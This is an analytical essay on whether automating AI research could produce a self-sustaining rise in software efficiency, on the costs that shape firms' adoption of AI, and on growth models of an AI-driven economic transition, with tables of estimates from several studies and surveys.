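Epoch AI's 13-fold annual price fall is 2.6 log points a year. If efficiency grew at that rate, efficiency returns would be 3.0. With a first doubling of 12 months, efficiency would then become infinite in under three years under the simple formula.

That calculation is wrong because the price fall partly reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins, neither of which comes from AI research. It also reflects savings that developers achieved through larger training runs. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a developer can cut inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep doing this.

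Tadepalli gives half the weight to the algorithmic part of the fall in price and a sixth to each of three estimates from training. The last column below shows each rate divided by the 0.86 growth in staff.

| Measure of efficiency growth | Log points per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a benchmark score, all causes | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Algorithmic part of the price fall | 1.17 | 1.4 |
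| Compute to train a language model to a given level | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Compute to train an image-recognition model to a given level | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Training gains that don't depend on the size of the run | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 0.92 | 1.07 |

Knowing the true efficiency rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The acceleration sustained itself in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

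The answer also depends on how research effort is measured. Counting experiment compute as well as staff raises the growth of research effort to about 1.15 log points a year and lowers efficiency returns to 0.8. But AI companies also use ideas from elsewhere, and research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. Dividing efficiency growth by that rate would give returns above 4.

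### Other estimates of the returns

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. They judged that language models became twice as efficient about every six months, the midpoint between estimates of about eight months for training and about four months for running the models. The four-month estimate is based on prices, so it has the same problem as the 13-fold figure, though Eth and Davidson think software caused most of the fall in prices. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, a six-month doubling time would give an r of about 1.6.

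Davidson and Houlden began with image recognition, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They then adjusted this figure for fully automated research with a fixed supply of chips.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count gains in ability as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
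| Stop the growth of experiment compute | 3 |
| Stop the growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for ideas getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their 1.2 is close to Tadepalli's 1.07, but this is weak confirmation because the figure depends on large adjustments, most of them sized by judgement. The upward adjustments nearly tripled it, and the downward ones more than cancelled that increase.

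Tadepalli also lists two estimates from Epoch AI and one from a study of computer chess by Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, mainly inference efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, adjusted from image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Epoch AI, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
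| Epoch AI, image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only Epoch AI's estimate for language models has a range entirely above one. The estimates also measure different things. Some use the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed for inference.

Newer evidence on training would raise some of these figures. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, whereas several earlier calculations of r had used threefold. Epoch AI also warned that existing models attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs, which would make r too high.

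### Experiments and large training runs

Most estimates of r come from years when researchers' computing power was growing quickly. If the number of chips stayed fixed, AI could propose far more ideas than a company could test. The Epoch AI essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. Other ideas do badly in small tests but work in large ones. For example, training models to reason might have looked like a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

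The Cobb-Douglas formula that Greenblatt and Cotra used gives AI labour weight α and experiment compute weight 1 − α, so doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research output by 2^α instead of 2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long as the last, and r must exceed 1/α, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate.

| Weight on labour (α) | r needed | Each doubling's length relative to the last, if r = 1.07 |
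|---|---|---|
| 1 (experiments never run short of chips) | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's value) | 1.8 | 1.31 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 1.52 |

The lowest weight matches an estimate, which Tadepalli cites, that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending. Economists often use an input's share of spending as its weight. With Greenblatt's weight, only Epoch AI's central estimate for language models clears the bar, and with the lowest weight none do. (Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already allows for fixed experiment compute, so the usual threshold of one applies to it.)

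Interviews with researchers for the AI 2027 forecast, which Davidson and Houlden report, suggest a smaller obstacle. The researchers thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%. If that ratio held at every scale, compute would have a weight of about 0.22 and r would need to exceed only 1.3. But the researchers were imagining a cut they had not experienced, and a company with thousands of AI researchers per chip cluster would be far outside the conditions they know.

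#### Whether labour can replace compute

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it and, as Tadepalli reports, got two very different results. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that extra AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments it could support at the scale of the leading models, they got −0.10 (standard error 0.18). An elasticity can't be negative, so this is effectively zero, and extra researchers would add nothing once a company is running all the full-size experiments it can.

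The two measures diverge because leading models keep getting larger. If a company gets ten times as many chips but a full-size experiment also needs ten times as much compute, the company can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Its compute has grown tenfold by the first measure but not at all by the second. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from smaller experiments.

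Forethought's two papers offer several replies. With better algorithms, experiments on models of a given ability need less computing power, so the same chips could run more of them. Companies can also use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs, which now take months. Davidson and Houlden modelled this in a variant of their simulations, and their broad conclusion stayed the same.

Davidson and Houlden also point out that the number of full-size experiments has not grown in recent years, because leading models grew along with the supply of chips. Holding chips fixed would therefore slow research less than it seems. This is a good argument against an elasticity of exactly zero. If full-size experiments were a strict limit, progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find, but Epoch AI thinks progress may have sped up. The argument doesn't show that a thousand times as many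 researchers could make good use of the same number of experiments.

Tadepalli's simulations can't settle this because the model doesn't include experiment compute. If experiments are a serious limit, the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration is lower than the 49% suggests.

#### Gains that depend on larger training runs

A fixed number of chips would also stop training runs from growing, and some past gains in efficiency depended on that growth. The small experiments that showed the transformer's advantage growing with scale traced most of the gains between older designs and modern language models to two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both save more compute in larger runs. Tadepalli reports that the experiments accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 depended on scale. The remaining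 2.6-fold gain over eleven years gives the 0.09 in the table of efficiency rates.

If that were the full explanation, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would make very slow progress unless they found improvements of a different kind. But the experiments used small models, with results extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and didn't test improvements made after the main training run. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. AI could perhaps keep improving training data and practice tasks using the chips a company already has.

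The essay concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration is possible but less likely than its writer had thought. It gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year of automating AI research. The general conclusion is reasonable, because most central estimates of r are between 0.8 and 2, and even a moderate shortage of compute for experiments raises the threshold above most of them. An acceleration on fixed hardware is more likely to fade than to sustain itself, but the measurements are too poor to rule out either.

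### The slower loop through revenue and chips

Hardware won't stay fixed in practice. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips that run more agents, more experiments and larger training runs. This loop relieves the bottlenecks above but is slower, partly because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI.

The supply of computing power is growing quickly, but chip sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, when the computing power sold each quarter rose about sixfold. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents has grown much faster than raw computing power. One reason is that new chips' inference performance can improve far more than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* adds figures for the two largest American AI developers.

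| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Total AI computing power, latest year | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |

Growth in chips can keep progress going even when r is too low for software to do so alone. Suppose AI does all the research, r is 0.8, and labour and experiment compute have equal weight. More chips raise both inputs, while better efficiency raises only labour. In the long run, measured in log points,

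growth in efficiency = r × (growth in chips + ½ × growth in efficiency).

If computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year (0.96 log points), efficiency growth settles at about 3.6-fold a year (1.27 log points), close to the current rate of algorithmic progress. With these values, steady growth in hardware produces steady growth in efficiency. Progress would keep accelerating only if the growth rate of the chip supply also kept rising.

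That would be hard to finance. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a much faster build-out would require dramatic changes in the economy. At 2.5-fold growth a year, spending would pass $6 trillion in two years if chips didn't get any cheaper. If performance per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, spending would still reach about $2.8 trillion.

The current build-out is already based on a large expected increase in revenue. In October, Stewart put annualized revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Li and Bye calculate that the leading developers' revenue will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. But only a fifth of the computing power in their estimate would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion if it served paying customers at current prices.

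Falling prices make that revenue harder to reach, because price cuts bring in little or no extra revenue when the elasticity of demand is near one. Li and Bye therefore see a risk that there will be more agents than customers want. In that case, developers such as Anthropic that have contracts they can't cancel would still have to pay for the chips. Investors would probably finance fewer new data centres, and the loop through revenue would slow, but companies could use the spare capacity on existing chips for research.

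Compute could also run short. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Sevilla expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. An AI company would also have to divide its chips between customers, whose payments would help fund the next data centre, and research agents, which would help make its existing chips more productive.

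## What cheaper AI changes in a firm's decision to adopt

An AI company can give its own researchers a new model as soon as it is ready. Most other firms need longer because they have to fit the model into existing work, check its output and answer for its mistakes. Tokens are often a small part of the total cost of adopting a model, so the effect of a price cut on adoption depends heavily on the kind of work.

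### What counts as adoption

Adoption can mean anything from one employee trying a chatbot to a department that runs itself. Four degrees are worth separating:

- any use: someone at the firm uses AI for work, or the firm pays for it
- regular use: employees rely on it every week or every day
- a redesigned process: the firm has reorganized a job so that AI does part of it
- work without a person: AI finishes the job and nobody supervises it.

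Most published adoption rates count any use of AI, and they range from about a tenth of firms to nearly nine tenths. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the US Census Bureau's survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses in rotation, and The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports the EU's official figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with one of workers and one of executives. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries.

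| What the source counts | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services (Census Bureau, old question) | October 2025 | about 10% |
| US firms using AI in any business function (Census Bureau, new question) | September 21 to October 4, 2026 | 24.6% |
| EU firms with at least 10 employees using AI (Eurostat) | 2025 | 20% |
| US businesses on Ramp paying for an AI product | October 2026 | 56.8% |
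| Firms in four countries using AI, according to their executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | published February 2026 | 69% |
| US employees whose firm uses AI (Allen) | November 2025 | 78% |
| Organizations regularly using AI in at least one function (McKinsey) | May to June 2026 | nearly 90% |
| US workers using generative AI at work (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers using it every day (Allen) | November 2025 | 12% |

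Changing only the wording of a survey question can nearly double the measured rate of AI adoption among firms. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "in any of its business functions", and the rate rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the old question probably missed most uses in marketing, administration and accounting. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for some business purpose as use it for production. Applying that ratio to the United States gave a projected rate of 34%, twice what the new question found. Part of that gap may come from Eurostat's method, which shows firms a list of eight AI technologies instead of asking one general question.

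The bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, to comply with an executive order, and the question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). More businesses then answered that they did not know whether they used it (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026). The 24.6% in the table comes from the last survey before this change, so later rates may not be comparable.

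Estimates of AI adoption depend as much on whether a survey weights firms equally or by employment as on how it words its questions. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce, and large firms use AI more. If 17 of 99 firms with 10 employees each use AI, and so does one firm with 1,000 employees, then 18% of the firms use AI, but 59% of the employees work at one that does. Allen thinks such differences explain much of the gap between the late-2025 adoption estimates of 18% of firms and 78% of employees. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

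Ramp's figure covers only its own customers, and the heaviest AI users among them are mostly technology, finance and technical-services firms with venture capital. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's September data as "more than half of all businesses", which is too broad. Ramp also counts a business as an adopter if it makes a single payment for an AI product in the month, however little it uses the product.

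#### Use is broad but shallow

Evidence on deeper adoption is much less dramatic. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey use AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%. Of those that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. Among firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

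Some employees use AI before their firm has formally adopted it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. A firm whose workers use AI before it has formally adopted it gets some benefit without changing any process.

The best current evidence on whether AI is working without a person comes from which days of the week firms use tokens. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of a week's tokens. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) found that Sunday's share among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share of card payments is almost the same, at 6.5%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

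The inference is reasonable but indirect. An agent that processes invoices without supervision would also be busiest on weekdays, because that is when invoices arrive. The weekend share could also have fallen because the customers changed from programmers who work odd hours to ordinary offices. Still, a large shift to agents that work continuously should have raised the weekend share.

### The firm's calculation

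A firm that considers giving a task to AI can compare the employee's cost with

cost per task = inference + checking + expected cost of failure + (integration cost ÷ number of tasks)

The expected cost of failure is the chance of a failure times the cost of fixing it. Integration is the one-off work of connecting the model to the firm's systems, reviewing its security, training staff and changing procedures.

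Suppose a task takes an employee one hour, which costs the firm $60. An AI model does it for $2 of inference, and the employee spends 15 minutes checking the result, at a cost of $15. One time in five the result is useless and the employee has to do the full hour of work, which adds an average of $12. The task therefore costs $29 with AI, not counting the cost of integration.

If the price of inference falls tenfold, the total falls only to $27.20. If the price stays the same but a better model cuts failures to 5% and checking to five minutes, the total is $2 + $5 + $3, or $10.

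All three totals are well below $60, but some firms still hesitate because of the cost of integration. The table assumes that integration costs $100,000 and that the firm has 500 such tasks a year.

| Change | Cost per task | Saving per task | Years to recover the integration cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $29.00 | $31.00 | 6.5 |
| Inference becomes ten times cheaper | $27.20 | $32.80 | 6.1 |
| Failures fall to 5% and checking to $5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 4.0 |
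| Integration becomes half as expensive | $29.00 | $31.00 | 3.2 |

Few managers would approve a project that takes six years to pay for itself, especially when the technology changes every few months. A firm with 50,000 such tasks a year would recover the same $100,000 in less than a month. This could be one reason large firms are more likely to use AI. In Census data averaged over six surveys to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 22.1% of those with 10 to 19. The share was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among firms with one to four employees, perhaps because an owner can use a chatbot without having to integrate anything.

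Spending data also suggest that the price of inference isn't holding back the typical firm. The median business on Ramp spends about $16 per employee a month on AI, the cost of 16 minutes of labour in the example. A tenfold price cut would save it less than $15 per employee a month. Firms reported much higher spending when the Atlanta Fed (2026) asked them in March about the total they spend on AI adoption, with $1,358 per employee in 2025 and an expected $2,068 in 2026. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but some of the gap may be spending on things other than tokens.

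#### How a price cut can buy reliability

The example understates the importance of price in one respect, because a price cut can let a firm switch to a better model. Suppose the more reliable model in the example had cost $20 per task when it came out. The total would have been $20 + $5 + $3, or $28, only $1 less than the total for the cheap model. A tenfold price cut would lower that total to $10, saving $18 per task, while the same proportional cut on the model the firm already uses would save $1.80.

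In 2025, OpenRouter's customers moved to better models and kept paying about the same per token. Demirer and colleagues add in the 2026 journal version of their study, which *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes, that many tasks that were too expensive to automate a year earlier had become worthwhile.

Inference can also be a large part of the cost when agents work for hours. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, compared with $480 for eight hours of the $60-an-hour labour in the example. A firm that wanted to use agents this heavily would care a great deal about the price of inference.

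### Where price decides

Price matters most when a firm has a huge number of small tasks and mistakes do little harm. Suppose a retailer could sort 10 million customer comments a month by topic, and each sorted comment is worth half a cent. An employee would take 20 seconds per comment, so nobody has done the job. If inference costs 2 cents per comment, AI would cost $200,000 a month for $50,000 of benefit. After a tenfold price cut, it would cost $20,000 and be worth doing. Checking a random sample of a thousand comments would add only a few hundred dollars. The DANDI project is a real example.

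Price also determines whether a firm should use AI for a task when it can make many attempts and test each one automatically. Suppose a model has a 2% chance on each attempt of finding a way to make a slow program run faster, and an automatic test shows whether it has succeeded. The firm will need 50 attempts on average. At $2 each, they cost $100, so a programmer who can do the job in an hour is cheaper. At 20 cents each, they cost $10, so the model is cheaper even though 98% of its attempts fail.

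With such a low success rate, the test has to be very accurate. If it wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a hundred, about a third of the accepted results will be wrong, because bad attempts are so much more common than good ones. If it wrongly accepts one in a thousand, about 5% of the accepted results will be wrong. Making many attempts at a legal opinion or a marketing plan would help much less, since no automatic test can tell which is best.

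OpenRouter's records show the same division between kinds of work. In the 2025 version of their study, Demirer and colleagues found that customers used models close to the best available for programming but much weaker ones for translation and role-play. *State of AI* also describes buyers who send routine, high-volume work to cheap models and pay more for work where the outcome matters.

Many buyers turn down even a price cut close to the tenfold one in the example. On OpenRouter, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, but they accounted for about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the scores may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers worry about privacy, reputation and support. Ramp estimates that at most 3.6% of its business customers used open-weight models in August 2026.

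The price cuts of autumn 2026 did not bring a rush of new adopters either. Kharazian reports that the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose by 0.66 percentage points in September and 1 point in October, while token prices kept falling. Two months is a short time for a firm to plan a project, so more firms could still adopt AI later in response to the cuts.

### Checking, liability and integration

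In the journal version, Demirer and colleagues divide the cost of adopting any new technology into the cost of access and use and the cost of reorganizing the firm. The German newsletter article *KI ist anders* reprints much of this argument. Steam power and electricity took 40 years or more to spread widely, and computers took about 25. Part of electricity's delay came from building power grids, but even after electricity was cheap, factories took a generation to rearrange their floors around many small motors instead of one central steam shaft.

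A firm with an internet connection can start using AI with an account and a few lines of code, without waiting for a new grid to be built. The price of using it keeps falling, but the firm still has to pay for reorganizing its work. A hospital that wants to use AI to help with diagnosis has to redesign how its staff work, obtain regulatory clearance, retrain people and settle who is liable for errors. A law firm has to set up quality control and follow professional rules that are still changing.

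Liability changes the arithmetic because the worst errors are the ones that nobody catches. In the $29 example, the employee notices every failure. Suppose instead that one result in 200 contains an error that slips through and costs the firm $10,000. That adds $50 per task, and the total of $79 is more than the employee's $60. Free inference would only lower it to $77. (A fair comparison would also count the errors that the employee makes when working alone.)

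Checking can also set a minimum cost. If a professional rule requires a 15-minute review of every result, and each review costs $15, the task can't cost less than that, however good or cheap the model is. A firm can reduce this cost only by checking a sample, automating the check or persuading the regulator that the review is no longer necessary. All three require a record of how often the model fails at that job, which takes time to build.

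Integration costs also affect which price cuts benefit a firm. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) explains that each new AI supplier adds a security review, a billing system and a set of usage records to reconcile. It cites figures showing that only 11% of corporate teams changed model supplier in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier. A firm benefits at once when an existing supplier cuts prices, but the savings from switching to a cheaper rival must first justify the cost of approving it.

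Many firms add suppliers without dropping the old one. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, or about half of those that paid for AI. Firms with several approved suppliers can move work to whichever is cheapest, so they should benefit from later price cuts sooner.

### Cheaper software and the cost of integration

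AI coding tools could lower the cost of integration in several ways. For a firm like the one with 500 tasks a year, that cost matters more than the price of tokens.

A connector is code that lets a model read from and write to a system such as a customer database or an accounting program. Writing one mostly means studying the documentation, converting data between formats and handling errors, which coding agents do fairly well. Agents can also help replace an old system whose original programmers have left. They can read the code, write tests that record how it behaves and translate it into a modern language. The firm then runs both versions on the same transactions and compares the results before it switches. A small firm can also have an agent build a program for its own unusual procedure, even if no software company would have found such a program worth selling.

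The saving applies only to the engineering. Suppose engineering makes up half of the $100,000 integration cost, and security review, training and new procedures make up the rest. If AI makes the engineering four times cheaper, the total falls to $62,500 and the payback period falls from 6.5 years to 4. Even if the engineering were free, the firm would still pay $50,000. For the same reason, faster coding doesn't speed up research by an equal amount.

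If progress in coding made integration cheaper, it would speed up adoption in ordinary firms directly, even if it did little for AI research. This would also link two parts of the case for a rapid transition.

The evidence on whether integration projects have become cheaper is indirect and mixed. Direct evidence would compare the cost of the same kind of project in 2024 and 2026. Ramp's data show that firms spend heavily on AI for engineering, but not how much of the resulting software connects AI to other work. Spending by customer-service teams has grown rapidly since June, which suggests that some firms can put AI into a new process within months. But in the study of GitHub developers, AI tools increased the number of releases far less than the amount of code. If firms' internal projects follow the same pattern, AI will reduce the cost of a finished integration much less than the cost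 of writing its code.

There is little sign that firms are replacing the software they buy with programs of their own. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, reports that revenue growth at software companies without AI products, as measured by payments through Stripe, sped up in 2026. Widespread replacement should have slowed it. The faster growth is consistent with cheaper connectors, since a firm that can easily link its programs may want to buy more of them.

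Firms can also avoid much of the engineering by buying a finished AI product. If a software company spends $1 million to connect a model to a common accounting program and sells the result to 1,000 firms, each pays about $1,000 for work that might have cost it $50,000 alone. Demirer and colleagues think such products are still at an early stage outside a few industries, but the market is growing quickly. Tedeschi found that the combined revenue of the same group of nearly 20,000 AI businesses on Stripe roughly doubled in the year to November 8, 2026. The typical business's revenue grew 41%, so the larger sellers gained most. Some of these businesses sell image generators or coding assistants, which don't necessarily help other firms with integration.

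### How much of the evidence is out of date

People who expect fast adoption object that surveys showing shallow use and stalled projects reflect older models. The objection has some force, because the detailed Census questions and the surveys Allen compares date from late 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, when few firms had experience with agents that could finish a long task. A project that failed because the model made too many mistakes might succeed today, as the example's fall from $29 to $10 illustrates.

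Later data support part of the objection. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of US businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. By early October it was 24.6%, so most of the year's growth came after May. Bonney and colleagues had found that firms' plans implied about 22% by the autumn, and actual use was somewhat higher. Newer models and lower prices arrived over the same months, so it's unclear from these figures which mattered more.

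But newer models do less for a project that stalled over liability, staff training or an old database. Many firms also remain uninterested. Friesen (2026) reports in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* that 52.7% of Canadian businesses still had no plans to use AI, although the share with plans had more than doubled since 2024. The newest evidence on the depth of adoption is also recent. The low Sunday share of token use dates from the third quarter of 2026, and the best models failed Epoch AI's test of real staff work in November. Current models have brought more firms to the first degree of adoption, but their employees still supervise most of the work.

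## From adoption to economy-wide change

About a quarter of US businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026, mostly for a few tasks that employees still supervised. A rapid economic transition would require that use to raise output and change jobs across the whole economy within years.

### What would count as a rapid transition

Economists have no agreed threshold for a rapid economic transition. A reasonable one would be that within about ten years, annual growth at least doubles and stays at that level, the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) moves by several percentage points, and people change occupations or leave work at much higher rates than usual. Faster growth alone would not be enough, since a boom in building data centres can raise output for a year or two while other industries work as before. An economy growing at 2% a year, roughly the recent US rate,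 doubles in 35 years, compared with 18 years at 4%, about seven at 10%, and less than three at 30%.

Most economists expect growth far below the higher rates. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year. In a "rapid" scenario where AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year, with the share of adults who work or look for work falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

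According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. In that scenario, the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. The survey came out in March 2026, before most of the year's new models. But the experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about when it would arrive, and newer models don't resolve the disagreement over its effects.

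### Why wider coverage matters more than lower prices

Suppose a building firm has 100 workers who put up 100 houses a year. Twenty do the planning and paperwork, 80 do the building, and every house needs both. AI then does all the planning and paperwork for free. If the 20 office workers can build as well as the others, the firm puts up 125 houses a year. Output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25, and cheaper AI can't raise it further. If the office workers can't build, the firm still puts up 100 houses, but with 80 people.

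If freed workers and money can move to the remaining tasks, and nothing can replace those tasks, then

output multiple = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

where s is the share of costs that AI's tasks used to account for, and k is how many times cheaper AI makes them.

| Share of costs AI covers | Tasks 10 times cheaper | Tasks 100 times cheaper | Tasks free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
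| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If AI does work that originally made up 20% of costs, at a tenth of the price of human labor, making it free would raise output by only 2.5%. Extending it to work that made up 50% of costs, at the same price, would raise output by 49%.

Each gain also happens only once. A 25% increase spread over ten years adds about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, which then returns to its old rate. Growth stays high only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining work. Going from 80% to 90% coverage doubles the limit, and so does going from 90% to 95%.

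The limit on output is higher if firms and customers can partly make up for scarce human work with more of what AI does. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. They calculate that unlimited free software would raise US output by less than 1%, because software makes up only about 2% of it. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP, and if AI did all of it for free, output would rise by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.75, the same change would more than triple output.

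These calculations assume that the people whose work AI takes over add nothing elsewhere, whereas Tadepalli's ceiling on research output assumes they move to the remaining tasks. Applying that formula to the whole economy, with the same elasticity of 0.3, raises the gain from free cognitive work to 78%. AI's effect on output therefore depends heavily on how many accountants and programmers could become nurses or electricians, which neither formula can predict.

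### Growth models with bottlenecks

In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. In their model, the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back growth, but growth can still explode if AI takes over both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti build on that model and fit it to US history. They estimate that people did 67% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023. If machines had improved only at the tasks they already did in 1950, 87% of the growth since then in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain) would not have happened. This is historical evidence that coverage is important. But they got their list of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

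They then project two futures. If AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite value means the model has stopped describing a real economy, but it indicates extremely fast growth beforehand. The second case is a thought experiment, since it starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

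The two futures differ in how fast people's share of tasks shrinks, 1.7% a year in the first and 4% in the second. Jones and Tonetti's simplified formula puts the threshold for explosive growth at about 1.75%, barely above the historical rate. At a rate just above that threshold, though, growth would take a very long time to explode.

AI's progress on tests is far faster than this. Tadepalli's figures imply that the share of AI research tasks only people can do has been shrinking by more than 90% a year. That estimate comes from software and research tasks with clear goals, and it measures what AI can do, not what firms use it for. But if even a fiftieth of that pace carried over to work across the economy, the share of tasks only people can do would shrink by about 5% a year, faster than in Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry case.

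### Models in which growth explodes

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two kinds of feedback. Discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

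After that reply, the main disagreement is over the pace of automation. The simulation also assumes that AI already does all software research, whereas current agents still do poorly at open-ended research. Estimates differ on whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration. Still, the result shows why looking at one industry at a time can understate growth.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue more generally, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so if AI eventually does everything, growth should be very fast for some period. Growth could stay modest throughout only if many years passed between AI first speeding up the economy and AI being able to do all the work. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, assuming someone develops AI that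 can replace most human labour.

Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), links investment in computing power to the tasks AI can do and to economic output. It includes some bottlenecks, such as inputs that an economy can't produce more of. But it uses one fixed number for how easily AI can replace human labour, although this varies between jobs and over time. It also omits regulations that could reserve work for human lawyers or judges, so it may make the transition look too fast.

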